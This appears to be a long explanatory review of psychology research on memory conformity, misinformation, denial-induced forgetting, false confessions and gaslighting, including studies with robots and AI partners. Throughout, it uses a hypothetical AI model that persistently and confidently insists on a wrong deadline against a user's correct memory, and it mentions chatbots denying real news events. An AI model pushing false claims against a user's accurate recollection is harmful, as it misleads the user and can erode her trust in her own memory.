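People probably resist misinformation better when they notice that it conflicts with what they remember. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, suggest that misinformation works better after a long delay because people are then less able to notice the conflict. In *Online misinformation can distort witnesses’ memories*, pairs of people discussed a film without knowing that they had watched slightly different versions. Those who questioned a partner's wrong detail mostly gave the correct answer later when tested alone, while those who let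 it pass mostly got it wrong. This doesn't prove that objecting protects a memory, since people with stronger memories are more likely to object.

An excellent memory may not protect people from misinformation. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues describe a study in which people who can recall their own past in exceptional detail accepted misinformation as often as anyone else.

Persistent pushback also repeats the misinformation, which makes it more effective. In another experiment that Loftus, Sutton and colleagues describe, people watched a film of a burglary and a police chase, then answered questions in which wrong details appeared once or three times. The repeated details misled them more, especially when they came in different forms, such as speech and writing. An assistant would repeat its mistake in much the same way if it argued for the 24th in a chat, put that date in the user's plan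 and then read it out in a reminder.

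## How often do people give up a correct memory when another person contradicts it?

In most of the experiments described so far, people got the wrong detail from a questionnaire or a written account. In memory-conformity experiments, they get it from another person, usually someone who seems to have witnessed the same event. This is closer to a dispute with an AI assistant, because a person can disagree openly and sound sure. But the field's best-known figures measure how often people adopt extra details from a partner, not how often they give up a correct memory.

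Three employees were in the shop where Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, by Wright, Memon and colleagues, recounts that two of them at first thought he had been alone. The third was confident that McVeigh had an accomplice, and after discussing it with him, the other two came to believe it too. *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses*, by Gabbert, Wright and colleagues (2012), adds that this led to a costly police hunt for the second man. Months later, the third employee acknowledged that he might have been remembering another customer.

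### Taking on details from someone else

In 2003, Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan introduced an experimental design that many researchers have since copied. Two people watch what they believe is the same video of a crime, but each sees a version filmed from a different angle. *The intoxicated co-witness* explains that a theft may be visible in one version and hidden in the other. The pair then discuss what they saw, and each takes a memory test alone. In the 2003 experiment, 71% of those who had discussed the video reported at least one of two details that only their partner had seen.

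None of those people had to give up a memory to do this. Someone whose camera angle hid the theft has no memory of whether it happened, so a partner who apparently watched the same video can fill that gap without contradicting her. In the deadline example, the equivalent would be the assistant telling the user that her colleague had also asked for a one-page summary. She might well believe it, but it wouldn't conflict with anything she remembered hearing. The 71% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often she would give up her memory of "the 14th".

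Experiments with a planted partner also mostly test whether people accept false additions, rather than whether they give up correct memories. In a design that Henry Roediger, Michelle Meade and Erik Bergman published in 2001, two people look at household scenes and then recall the contents together. One of them works for the researchers and names some objects that weren't there. When tested alone afterwards, participants falsely recall many of those objects too. The planted partner usually makes only a few mistakes, and Numbers, Meade and Perga (2014) note that people are likely to repeat them in their own later accounts. Because the partner is usually right, the design is a fairly realistic model of AI assistants, which are also right most of the time.

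### Giving up details they had seen

In 2000, Daniel Wright, Gail Self and Chris Justice tested whether people abandon something they saw when another person contradicts it. They gave both members of a pair a storybook of 21 colour pictures showing a crime. The copies were the same except that the culprit had an accomplice in one and acted alone in the other. When the two people answered questions separately, they disagreed about the accomplice, in line with what each had seen. Gabbert and colleagues report that after the two discussed the story and answered again, most pairs agreed, and the person who had been more confident at the start tended to persuade the other.

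Since the two books differed, every pair that agreed included one person who was now wrong about their own book. If most pairs agreed, at least a quarter of participants dropped a correct answer within minutes of giving it. They did so after talking with one other person, who had no special authority and was honestly describing what they had seen.

The MORI technique makes such conflicts harder to detect. Researchers project two versions of a film onto one screen, and each viewer wears polarised glasses that let through only one of them. The viewers sit side by side and have no reason to suspect that they are watching different versions. One weakness is that researchers have to tell participants that the glasses will make their vision less sharp, which gives them a reason to doubt what they saw.

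In *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories*, 36 pairs watched a film at home on their own computers about an electrician stealing from a house. Partners saw versions that differed in eight details, such as whether he put on a red or a black cap. They then discussed four of these details over video, with a minute for each question. When tested individually afterward, people were right 74% of the time about details they hadn't discussed, but only 38% of the time when their partner had given them a wrong answer.

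If the first figure shows how many people would have been right without the conversation, then the conversation roughly halved the number of correct answers. This is a large effect, and studies using the original glasses in several countries found similar or larger ones. But nobody tested the participants before they talked, so the figures don't show who had a correct memory to begin with, and some may not have noticed the cap.

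The same problem affects the averages behind the previous section's point about open disagreement. When people had questioned a wrong detail, they were right about it 84% of the time, compared with 17% when they had let it pass. These figures come only from the half of participants who ever disputed anything. Some of the others presumably kept quiet because they had no objection to raise.

Others did remember something different and gave way anyway. The same paper cites a related MORI study that asked such people for their reasons. Up to 58.3% said they lacked confidence in their own recollection, and another 41.7% thought their partner knew better. Both reasons are forms of informational influence. Few of these people seem to have yielded out of politeness, in which case they could have gone back to their own version later.

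### Denying a face or accepting a new one

In another common design, people answer in turn. Schneider and Watkins (1996) showed pairs of people a list of words, then asked them whether various words had been on it. The partners took turns to answer first, and the second person's answers shifted strongly towards the first person's. Each person answers many questions, so researchers need fewer participants and can study separately what happens when a partner wrongly says a word was on the list and when a partner wrongly says it wasn't.

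*Graded Effects of Social Conformity on Recognition Memory* (Axmacher, Gossen and colleagues, 2010) tested how four planted partners affected people's memory for faces. In the short version of the experiment, people's recognition of faces they had seen fell in proportion to the number of partners who wrongly denied having seen them. People were less easily swayed about new faces, and their ability to reject these dropped significantly only when all four partners claimed to have seen them.

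That pattern suggests it could be easier to talk people out of something they saw than into something they didn't, which would be bad for the user with the deadline. But the pattern didn't appear in the longer version of the experiment, where the group affected both kinds of error in much the same way. A person who denies having seen a face may also have already forgotten it. To rule that out, researchers have to record each person's answer privately before anyone contradicts it.

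### Does being right help?

People are probably less likely to give up a correct memory than an incorrect one, mostly because people who are right also tend to have stronger memories. The most direct evidence available is Wright and Villalba's 2012 report that conformity affects inaccurate memories more than accurate ones. Overall conformity rates therefore exaggerate the danger to correct memories, because they include many people who were wrong to begin with and had weaker memories.

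*Playing nice* similarly found that people who remembered less well conformed more to a group's answers. The correlation was only about −0.32, so many people didn't fit this pattern.

*Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity* divided its results by how sure people were of their first answers. Thirty-eight participants watched 45 three-second animations of human movements and then judged whether each of 90 animations was one they had seen. They answered on a slider from −100 (certain no) to +100 (certain yes). They then saw a computer-generated answer presented as another person's and could move the slider.

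In 517 cases, the first such answer was on the opposite side from the participant's own. Participants switched sides in 44.8% of these cases. About 97% of the switches came from people whose initial confidence was 30 or less out of 100. Initial confidence averaged 15 among those who switched and 36 among those who didn't.

The 97% is weaker evidence than it seems. The study's design rarely paired a highly confident answer with an opposing one, so most of the people who could switch were unsure. The researchers also grouped answers by confidence, not by whether they were correct. Still, a switching rate of nearly half shows that people who are only slightly sure can often be swayed without an argument or any sign that the other person has a better memory.

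Some participants became more confident in their answer after seeing someone disagree. The paper suggests that people with a fairly strong belief may take the disagreement as a sign that the other person is unreliable. Participants then saw two more answers, one at a time, and tended to settle on a side early and become surer of it. But those later answers were presented as coming from different people and could support either side, so this was a much easier test than facing one opponent who repeats the same claim.

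*Memory conformity for confidently recognized items* (2012) found that other people's reports influenced even confidently held memories, more so when the source seemed highly credible. *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity* describes earlier work in which people became less confident after several others contradicted them, whether or not they changed their answers. Someone who keeps her answer in one dispute may therefore be less sure of herself in the next.

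When people's memories are weak, how much they rely on someone else depends on what they think that person saw. Allan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs with human partners, in which participants studied household scenes for a longer or shorter time and believed that their partner had looked for either twice or half as long. Shorter viewing weakened memory in both groups, but it increased reliance on the partner only among those who thought their partner had seen more. This is sensible, but it requires people to know roughly what the other party could have seen. The user with the deadline might reasonably ask how an assistant that wasn't on the call could know what her colleague said.

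The strength of the memory also changes the effect of high stakes. In the experiment mentioned earlier, people yielded less when they thought that police and courts would use their answers, but the identification task was easy. Wright and colleagues explain that when the researchers made the task difficult, high stakes led people to follow a mistaken partner more often. People who could see that the partner was wrong stopped humouring them, while those who were unsure wanted to be right and trusted the partner over themselves. So if the deadline were going into a contract, the user would be safer only if she clearly remembered the call. If her memory had faded, the higher stakes might make her more likely to accept the assistant's date.

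### When people learn that the answers were random

Wright and colleagues compared secret with public answers and found large conformity effects in both cases, so embarrassment can't be the whole explanation. A person answering in secret may still conform because she thinks the others were right. To find out what she remembers, researchers have to give her a reason to ignore the others' answers.

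Micah Edelson and colleagues did that in *Following the Crowd* (2011), the brain-imaging experiment mentioned at the start. They used the design again with 92 men in *Opposing Effects of Oxytocin on Overt Compliance and Lasting Changes to Memory* (2014), which describes the procedure in detail. Participants first watched a documentary-style film in small groups. In the 2014 study, they also introduced themselves and learned that their group would be compared with others, to make them feel part of it.

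Three days later, each man worked alone to answer 400 questions about the film, choosing between two options and rating his confidence. One question asked whether a policeman had reached the attic by the stairs or by a ladder. His answers recorded what he remembered before anyone tried to influence him.

Four days later, he answered the same questions again, but first saw the answers that four others had supposedly given. For 60 to 80 questions that he had originally got right with medium confidence, all four answers were wrong. On some other questions, the answers supported him so he wouldn't become suspicious.

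A week later, the researchers told him that the four answers had been random and asked him to retake the test from his original memory of the film. Random answers carry no information, so he had no reason to follow or avoid them. If the researchers had said the answers were false, he could have worked out the truth by choosing the opposite.

The researchers counted an error as temporary if a participant gave the wrong answer in the second test but the right one in the third, and as persistent if he gave the wrong answer both times. They took temporary errors as outward agreement that had left the participant's memory intact.

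In the 2011 experiment, participants followed the group's wrong answers in about two-thirds of cases. After learning that the group's answers had been random, they returned to the correct answer in about 60% of those cases and kept the wrong one in the rest. This means that a week later, participants still gave wrong answers for a little over a quarter of the correct memories that the group had contradicted.

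This is the human experiment closest to the deadline case, because it starts with memories known to be correct. Some of its features probably raise the figure. Participants faced four opponents who all agreed, and Asch's students rarely yielded to just one. The 2014 version used only memories held with medium confidence. People also change some of their answers between tests when nobody has contradicted them, particularly when there are only two options, so the group can't have caused every persistent error. On the other hand, the four answers came without reasons and nobody responded to objections, whereas an assistant can give reasons and respond to objections.

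The amygdala and hippocampus activity described earlier accompanied only the lasting errors. In a follow-up, *Brain substrates of recovery from misleading influence*, Edelson, Dudai and colleagues (2014) proposed a model linking the amygdala's effect on the hippocampus during the group's influence to people's ability to correct the error later.

In the 2014 study, each of the 92 men received a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, for half of the second test and a placebo for the other half. Half of the men saw answers attributed to their group, and the rest saw answers attributed to computer programs. The main analysis excluded men who suspected a trick, leaving 63, but including them made no significant difference.

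Among men who saw their group's answers, oxytocin increased conformity by 6.2 percentage points, but the additional agreement didn't last. Temporary errors rose by 12.9 points, and persistent errors fell by 7.5. Oxytocin didn't increase conformity among men who saw the computers' answers. The researchers suggest that oxytocin made disagreement less stressful, so the men gave in more readily but also thought less about what the group had said.

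That explanation is speculative, and the fall in persistent errors is uncertain. The result comes from 31 men, and the researchers' estimated range for the fall is 0.3 to about 15 points. But if the result is right, how much a user agrees during a conversation could be a misleading sign of how much their memory has changed. A user who types "fine, the 24th" straight away might be less likely to lose the correct memory than one who spends ten minutes trying to work out how she could have misheard.

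### Do they remember it or just report it?

Some psychologists think that much of memory conformity happens when people decide what to report. Bodner, Musch and Azad (2009) argue in *Reevaluating the potency of the memory conformity effect* that earlier studies made the effect look more powerful than it is. They showed participants one of two versions of a video of a crime. Some participants then learned about details they hadn't seen by talking to a partner, some by reading another person's report, and some by watching the other version.

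All of these participants often reported the new details. But when the researchers asked where each detail came from, people attributed most of them mainly to the true source, not to the video they had watched first. They seem to have reported whatever they had learned about the crime, from any source, as someone might when telling a friend about it. In a second experiment, the researchers explicitly discouraged people from reporting details they remembered only from the other source, and conformity fell substantially.

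Other experiments found that people were more confused about where their memories came from. In one that Wright and colleagues describe, participants discussed an event with a partner, wrote their own accounts of it, and circled anything they remembered hearing from their partner but not seeing themselves. They circled only about half of the wrong details they had picked up, and said they remembered the rest from the original event.

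Meade and Roediger (2002) found a stronger effect with their planted partner. When participants repeated an object that the partner had made up, they usually said it had been in the scene, or that they had both seen it and heard about it. For a substantial number of these objects, many participants said they recollected seeing them. Warnings also helped less. *How social interactions affect emotional memory accuracy* (Kensinger, Choi and colleagues, 2016) reports that people in this research still endorsed the partner's errors at a high rate when the researchers warned them about social influence just before the test.

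The materials might explain some of the difference. An object that fits a cluttered room is easy to imagine having seen there, while a distinctive event in a crime video is easier to connect with the person who mentioned it. In an experiment by Kensinger and colleagues, a planted partner suggested items from categories people had studied two days before. People were less likely to accept emotional items, such as those related to a funeral, than neutral ones. A date mentioned on a work call is more like the neutral items because it has little emotion attached to it, and "the 24th" is as plausible as "the 14th".

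Bodner and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly to figures such as Gabbert's 71%, because reporting a partner's extra details is reasonable if nobody has said not to. It applies less to the persistent errors in Edelson's experiments. Those participants had already given the correct answer in private, and by the final test they knew the group's answers were worthless. But the test only asked them to choose an answer and rate their confidence, so it couldn't distinguish a new memory from a new belief.

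## What happens when someone denies an event you truly remember?

In most of the experiments so far, people saw or heard an answer that differed from their own. In denial experiments, someone tells a participant that something she saw or did never happened, which is closer to what the assistant does to the user with the deadline. Some of these experiments also measure belief and recollection separately, so they can show which of the two weakens.

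### Leaving it out next time

Merckelbach, van Roermund and Candel (2007), in *Effects of collaborative recall*, compared the effects of denying real details and making up false ones. Each of 90 students looked at complex scenes with a planted partner, and the two then took turns recalling what was there. The partner named details that hadn't been in the scenes to some students, and denied details that others had correctly recalled. The students then recalled the scenes again on their own. This time, 72% of the students whose partner had denied real details left out details they had mentioned before, and 52% of those whose partner had made things up included false details.

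A plain denial therefore seems to work at least as well as a false suggestion. But the 72% is only 21 of 29 students, and it doesn't measure what share of the denied details they left out. People also leave things out of a second account for ordinary reasons, and a student who still remembered a detail might have omitted it because she was no longer sure. The misled students scored higher on a questionnaire about compliance, the tendency to go along with others, which suggests that some of them changed only what they reported.

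A later experiment found no effect on memory. In *Denials in informal co-witness conversations do not affect memory for witnessed events* (Bücken, Mangiulli and Otgaar, 2024), pairs of people watched a film sequence of graphic physical and sexual violence. The next day, each pair talked about it for around seven minutes. In 31 of the pairs, the researchers had secretly told one person to deny one of the two kinds of violence. A week later, the deniers' partners recognised 64% of the real details, compared with 66% for people in honest pairs.

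Bücken and colleagues suggest that violence like this is too memorable for a denial to affect. The denials were also mild, since many people just said they didn't remember what their partner described. The type of test may matter too, because Merckelbach and colleagues left students to bring up details unprompted, while this test named each detail and asked whether it had been in the film. Someone who has become unsure of a detail may leave it out of her own account but still say yes when asked about it directly. A date mentioned on a work call is closer to the details in ordinary scenes than to a violent assault, so the earlier result is probably the better guide to the deadline case.

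Being contradicted may also make people less precise about things that nobody has disputed. In *The effects of co-witness discussion on confidence and precision in eyewitness memory reports*, by Rechdan, Hope and colleagues, 92 people watched a crime video and answered questions about it. A planted partner confidently agreed with their answers, confidently disagreed, or gave no feedback. When they later answered different questions alone, the people who had met disagreement gave fewer precise details than the others. Similarly, the user who has argued about the deadline might later say that the call was "early last week" when she could have said Tuesday morning.

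### Keeping the memory but not the belief

In the doctored-video experiment described at the start, researchers correctly told people that some of their memories were false, and their belief in those events fell much more than their memory of them. *Disowned recollections* (Mazzoni, Clark and Nash, 2014) kept most of that procedure but used true memories and a false correction. Twenty-four people copied 28 simple actions for 12 seconds each. Two days later they watched genuine clips from that session, then rated their memory and belief on the same eight-point scales.

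Four to six hours later, the researcher told them that two of the clips were fakes and that they had never performed those actions. They then rated six actions again, and their belief in the two disputed ones was significantly lower than in two others they had performed. Their memory ratings for the two pairs did not differ significantly.

Mazzoni and colleagues counted a memory as nonbelieved if its memory rating was at least two points above its belief rating. Before the denial, one of the 48 disputed actions (two per person) met this criterion. Afterwards, 14 did (29%), compared with five of the 48 performed actions that nobody had disputed. When the researchers required a gap of three points, ten disputed actions and one undisputed action qualified after the denial.

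The participants also rated 25 qualities of their memories, including visual detail and the feeling of travelling back in time. None of these distinguished the memories people firmly believed from those they doubted, though the doubted group had only 16 memories. If that holds more widely, the user can't predict whether she will keep trusting her memory from how clearly she hears her colleague's voice in it.

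Mazzoni and colleagues argue that participants really did lose belief and weren't just humouring the researcher, because several people who sharply lowered their belief in one disputed action kept most or all of their belief in the other. They also argue that someone who was pretending to agree should have lowered the memory rating too.

Their second reply is weaker because the researcher had told participants that the video had given them a false memory, so someone playing along could say they remembered the event vividly but didn't believe it had happened. The researchers accept that future experiments need a better check for this, though they also noticed that many participants seemed surprised and impressed at how easily they had been "tricked".

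The study was also too small to rule out a modest loss of recollection. Recollection did fall in the other experiments mentioned at the start, in which students performed some actions and imagined others. A week later, a researcher told them they had only imagined certain actions that they correctly remembered performing. In the larger experiment, with 85 students, belief in the challenged actions fell by an average of three points on a seven-point scale. Recollection also fell, but by about 0.6 of a point less than belief did. Denial may therefore weaken recollection too, though less than it weakens belief.

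It's less clear how much being true protects a memory. The 29% rate is almost the same as the 30% that Clark and colleagues found when they truthfully debunked false memories. But both studies were small, and in an earlier version of the experiment with performed and imagined actions, people gave up correct memories less often than mistaken ones.

Nonbelieved memories are fairly common outside the laboratory. Mazzoni and colleagues describe a survey of more than 1,500 adults in which over a fifth reported a vivid memory of something they no longer believed had happened to them. The main reason they gave was that someone had told them it hadn't. Presumably many of them were right to drop the belief, but nobody can say how many were wrong, because the survey had no recordings of the events to check against.

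### Who makes the denial

Participants in these experiments had good reason to defer to the researcher, who had been in the room and seemed to have the video evidence. *Denial-Induced Forgetting* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a denial works as well when it comes from someone with less authority.

In the larger of the two experiments, 100 students watched a six-minute video of an electrician stealing from a house, then answered 12 questions about it, eight of which concerned things the video had really shown. The experimenter denied one group of 25 students' answers to four of those eight questions. A planted fellow student who had supposedly seen the video did the same to another 25. Another 25 had to deny everything themselves, with replies such as "The man did not steal anything", and the remaining 25 answered honestly.

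The next day, the researchers found 11 nonbelieved memories of real details among the students the experimenter had contradicted, three among those the fellow student had contradicted, five among those who had made the denials themselves and one in the honest group. Otgaar and colleagues think the experimenter's denials had more effect because students assumed the experimenter knew more about the video. That is plausible, but only the difference between the experimenter's group and the honest group was statistically significant. In their other experiment, with 86 students and a set of pictures, the experimenter's denials produced a similar but smaller increase that could have been due to chance.

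The students the experimenter had contradicted also recalled fewer details of the video than those who had made denials themselves. The researchers suggest that the contradicted students may have remembered more than they were willing to report.

Like the experimenter, an assistant may seem to know far more than the user does, but unlike the experimenter, it had no part in the event. If people accept a denial because the other party could have witnessed the event, the user will probably give the assistant's version of the call little weight, but she may give it a lot if people defer to general authority.

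The students who had to make false denials remembered the video as well as the honest group did, but they were more likely to say, wrongly, that they had never discussed certain details with the experimenter. If an insincere "fine, the 24th" has the same effect, the user might later forget parts of her argument with the assistant while still remembering the call. However, these students had been told to deny things, and Bücken and colleagues found no such forgetting when people denied things in casual conversation.

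### Defending a memory or giving it up

*Defending or relinquishing belief in occurrence for remembered events that are challenged* (Scoboria and Henkel, 2020) proposes a model of how people respond when someone tells them that a vividly remembered event never happened. The challenge creates an uncomfortable conflict between the person's memory and what she has just heard, and she deals with it by comparing the qualities of the memory with the quality of the challenge. It also creates a conflict with the challenger, so she considers how agreeing or disagreeing could harm their relationship.

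She therefore has two things to settle: whether to go on believing that the event happened, and whether to agree with the challenger. In the deadline case, the possible combinations look like this:

| | She agrees with the assistant | She disagrees with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **She still believes she heard "the 14th"** | She types "fine, the 24th" and puts the 14th in her calendar | She tells the assistant it is wrong and plans for the 14th |
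| **She believes it less** | She decides she misheard and plans for the 24th | She insists on the 14th but messages her colleague to check |

The bottom right-hand cell is easy to overlook because a user who argues back may seem unaffected by the pushback.

The relationship should matter less with an assistant than with a boss or a spouse, since the user won't hurt its feelings or have to face it afterward. But disagreeing is still inconvenient if she can't get her plan until the argument is over. How her memory compares with the challenge is probably more important. She clearly remembers a voice, while the assistant has made a confident statement with no evidence about the call. She should keep her belief on this evidence, but she risks judging the challenge by how sure and well informed the assistant seems in general.

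Scoboria and Henkel have preliminary data supporting some parts of the model. In the experiments with performed and imagined actions, people were more likely to defend memories that came with a stronger feeling of reliving the action, which also fits the model. Timing may matter too. When the researcher challenged a memory immediately after the student had recalled it, belief stayed at the top of the scale after 44% of challenges, compared with 21% when the challenge came after the whole memory test and a break. The researchers treat this comparison as tentative because the figures come from two separate experiments. If it holds, the user would be more likely to keep believing her memory if the assistant challenged it just after she had thought back to the call than if the reply came while she was busy with something else.

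Students who defended their first challenged memory also tended to defend more of the next three than those who gave way. This could mean that some people are easier to persuade, or that giving way once makes it easier to do so again. Each of the four challenges concerned a different action, and the researcher didn't argue with students who objected or return to the same memory, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of persistently challenging one memory.

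### Confessing to something you didn't do

False accusations test a related kind of memory, because the accused person correctly remembers not doing something. In a 1996 experiment, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a key they had been warned not to touch. None of them had pressed it, but for some, a planted witness claimed to have seen them do it. Most of the students signed a confession. To find out whether they believed it, the researchers had another accomplice ask them in the waiting room what had gone wrong. A smaller number told this person, with no sign of doubt, that they had hit the wrong key.

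The waiting-room question is a good way to separate agreement from belief, because the student had no obvious reason to keep pretending. But a student who tells a stranger "I hit the wrong key" may have accepted the most likely explanation without remembering hitting it, or may want to avoid telling a long story. The method can't distinguish a new belief from a new memory. People who are typing quickly also remember very little about which keys they didn't touch, so they have weaker grounds for disagreeing than someone who remembers hearing a date.

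Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade used stronger evidence in 2009, when they falsely accused people of cheating in a computer gambling task. Some saw a doctored video of themselves cheating, while others only heard that a video existed. Those who saw it confessed with less resistance and more often seemed to believe they were guilty. Here too, researchers had to infer belief from what people said. Separate ratings of belief and memory, like those in *Disowned recollections*, would have made it clearer whether people's beliefs, their memories or both had changed.

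Police interrogations provide much more extreme cases. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* (Gudjonsson, 2021) distinguishes suspects who confess falsely because they can't cope with the pressure from suspects whom the police persuade that they committed the crime. Gudjonsson, a psychologist and former detective, became interested in the second kind after getting a false confession himself. He told the British magazine *The Psychologist* that a man who turned out to be innocent had accepted an accusation of theft, despite having no real memory of it, because he didn't trust his own memory under questioning.

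In 1982, Gudjonsson and James MacKeith named this condition memory distrust syndrome. Gudjonsson's later definition, given in Loterre's *memory distrust syndrome* entry, describes people who develop a deep distrust of their own recollections, which makes them especially prone to rely on outside cues and suggestions. It's enough for the suspect to stop treating his lack of any memory of the crime as evidence of innocence; he doesn't need to have a false memory of it.

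The best-documented examples come from Iceland, where six people were convicted over the disappearance of two men, Gudmundur and Geirfinnur, in the 1970s. *The Role of Memory Distrust in Cases of Internalised False Confession* found evidence of profound memory distrust in five of the six. Police held them in solitary confinement for 88 to 741 days, and questioned one of them, Sævar Ciesielski, for 340 hours. Lack of independent support during questioning was another important factor.

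A user can close the chat window, so these cases don't show how often a chatbot could produce the same result. But they do show that a person can come to rely on someone else's account of her own past without remembering any of it. They also suggest why isolation matters. The user with the deadline can ask her colleague what he said, while the suspects in Iceland had hardly anyone to ask except their accusers.

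How people feel about the questioner may matter too. Gudjonsson describes Engin Raghip, whose score on a suggestibility test was average before his murder trial but abnormally high when Gudjonsson tested him later. Raghip had been very suspicious of the first expert, who had annoyed him, and Gudjonsson went on to study how suspicion and anger relate to suggestibility. Suspicion might help explain why none of the people who posted their arguments with chatbots came to doubt themselves, since they were suspicious almost from the start. A user who likes and trusts her assistant may be easier to sway.

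### Is it gaslighting?

When a chatbot denies the truth, people often say it is gaslighting its users, as the headline about "seventeen" did. The word comes from a play, later a film, in which a husband tries to make his wife doubt her sanity. *A theoretical framework for studying the phenomenon of gaslighting* (Klein, Wood and Bartz, 2025) defines gaslighting as psychological manipulation that, over time, causes a victim to doubt their sense of reality. The paper rejects older explanations based on psychodynamic theory because no evidence could prove them wrong, and proposes that gaslighting works through ordinary learning.

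Their account relies partly on prediction error minimisation. The mind uses what it takes in to predict what will happen next and adjusts its expectations to fit, according to McGill University, where Willis Klein is based. People expect someone they love or trust to behave in certain ways. According to Discover Magazine's *Gaslighters Take Over the Learning Process, Making Their Targets Question Themselves*, a gaslighter does something surprising and then uses the surprise to teach the target that her mind is at fault. If this happens often enough, she learns to doubt her judgement in general.

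In this model, the target doesn't need any particular weakness. SciTechDaily quotes Klein as saying it could happen to anyone, "so long as they're trusting the wrong person", although he thinks later research may find that a history of trauma or certain attachment styles make some people more vulnerable. The model is still a proposal, and Klein hopes other researchers will test its parts.

The argument for applying the word to assistants is that the same learning could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the user's assistant has been right about nearly everything for months. When it denies what she heard, she is surprised, and it explains that she must have misheard. If this happened repeatedly, she might learn to distrust her memory as she would with a manipulative partner, and the harm would be much the same whether or not the assistant had a motive.

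The argument against calling this gaslighting is that manipulation is part of the definition. The denials of Maduro's capture seem to have come from a failure to search, not from an attempt to unsettle anyone, and calling them gaslighting encourages people to look for a motive when they should look for a software fault. Gaslighting also happens over time, usually in a relationship where the target has come to depend on the other person. A single argument about a date doesn't fit that description, even if the assistant never changes its answer.

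On the usual definition, the objection is the better argument, and "persistent pushback" describes the assistant's behaviour without assuming a motive. But the learning account still gives a reason to worry about repeated disputes with an assistant that someone trusts. The word would fit well enough if a person deliberately set up an assistant to deny things that a partner or employee remembered, because that person would be a manipulator using the assistant as a tool.

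## Do people adopt a machine's version of what they saw?

In all of those experiments, a person did the denying. Several research teams have tested people's memory after a robot, an AI partner or a chatbot gave them wrong information about something they had seen or read. Their results conflict, and in most cases the machine added a wrong detail without disputing anything people already remembered.

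### An AI that had "viewed" the same rooms

The household-scene experiments by Allan and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of an AI with a human. Their 296 volunteers were about 21 years old on average. Each participant studied pictures, such as a kitchen or an open toolbox, some for 30 seconds and others for two minutes. They then answered 30 two-choice questions about each picture, such as whether the bathroom window was open or closed. Before they answered most of the questions, the computer underlined the option their partner had supposedly chosen. In two of the three experiments, the partner was right on ten questions about each picture, wrong on ten, and gave no answer to the other ten.

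The researchers measured conformity by taking a participant's score on questions where the partner was right and subtracting her score on questions where the partner was wrong. If she got 80% right when the partner was right but only 55% when the partner was wrong, her conformity would be 25 points. Someone who ignored the partner would be at about zero. Part of the 25-point gap comes from correct answers that helped her, and the rest comes from wrong answers that misled her, though she may have been guessing on many of those questions anyway. The measure therefore doesn't show how many correct memories she gave up.

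By this measure, people treated the AI almost exactly as they treated the human. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that their partner was usually right six or eight times out of ten, when it was actually right only half the time. Participants followed the partner more when it had the better reputation, whether it was an AI or a person. They also followed it more on pictures they had seen for just 30 seconds. The short viewing increased reliance on the AI slightly more than reliance on the human, but that could be chance, and in the last experiment the difference went the other way.

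In the first experiment, though, people rated their own memory as less reliable when paired with an AI than when paired with a human, regardless of the AI's reputation or how long they had looked at the picture.

That gap nearly disappeared in the second experiment, where each answer came with a stated likelihood such as "very likely", and was gone in the third, where the likelihoods were also accurate. Allan and colleagues attribute this to the likelihoods, but they removed the reputations at the same time, which may also have contributed.

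Stated likelihoods that had no basis also made wrong answers more persuasive. In the second experiment, answers labelled "very likely" were right only half the time, like all the others. Participants still followed them more than answers labelled "as likely as not", and relied on them most after only a short look at the picture.

The AI partner had a better claim to know the answers than the assistant in the deadline case, since the researchers told participants that it had "viewed" the scenes. Whether anyone's memory changed in these experiments is also unclear. Participants could see the partner's choice on the screen while they answered, and nobody tested them again later without it, so they may simply have followed it.

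### Two robots with opposite effects

*Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (Huang, Cheng and Rajaram, 2023) reports two experiments, with 120 people in total, in which a social robot occasionally supplied wrong words before a recognition test rather than during it. Participants falsely remembered 77% of those words, and the robot influenced them as much as humans did. The words were emotionally neutral, so they weren't especially memorable.

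The robot probably didn't cause all of those errors, because people wrongly recognise some new words in any test of this kind. Like the 71% in Gabbert's experiment, the figure counts details people added, not correct memories they gave up.

The researchers also had the robot warn participants that its information might be wrong. A single warning made no difference. More frequent warnings about specific words made participants more cautious overall, but they still falsely remembered the words the robot had warned them about. This may be because a word can still feel familiar later despite the warning. If so, an assistant that says "I may be wrong, but I think it was the 24th" could still leave the user with a date that sounds right a week later.

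A decade earlier, *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers* (Bethel, Eakin and colleagues, 2013) reported a very different result. In that study, 101 people watched a slideshow of a crime, then answered questions about it from either a person or a small humanoid robot called NAO. The slides showed a man stealing money and a calculator from a drawer while pretending to fix a chair, according to Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013). Some witnesses got questions that mentioned objects not in the slides.

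When a person asked the misleading questions, witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of witnesses given no misinformation. When the robot asked them, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which used the same script as the human interviewers, and the researchers had told the humans to be as robotic as possible.

Each of the four groups had only about 25 people. The robot's effect was close to zero in this sample, but a study of this size could easily have missed an effect half as large as the human's. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that even the gap between the human and the robot might be due to chance.

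Adults also ignored robots in a version of Asch's line-judging experiment. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) had 60 adults judge lines alone, after three human accomplices, or after three small humanoid robots. The accomplices or robots all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The robots had no detectable effect, but adults who heard the human accomplices made significantly more mistakes in those rounds than adults who judged alone, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the accomplices'.

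Children responded differently. When the researchers repeated the robot part of the experiment with 43 children aged seven to nine, the robots' wrong answers made the children less accurate, and 74% of their errors in those rounds matched what the robots had said. The children did as well as usual when the robots were right, so the robots weren't just distracting them.

### Why would one robot mislead people and another not?

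Part of the answer may be that people had different reasons for following the robots. The adults in Vollmer and colleagues' study could see the lines, so they had little reason to follow anyone except to fit in, and they apparently felt no need to fit in with robots. In a memory test, people are often unsure and can use the help. Machines would then have informational influence on adults but little normative influence, which also fits the results with the AI partner.

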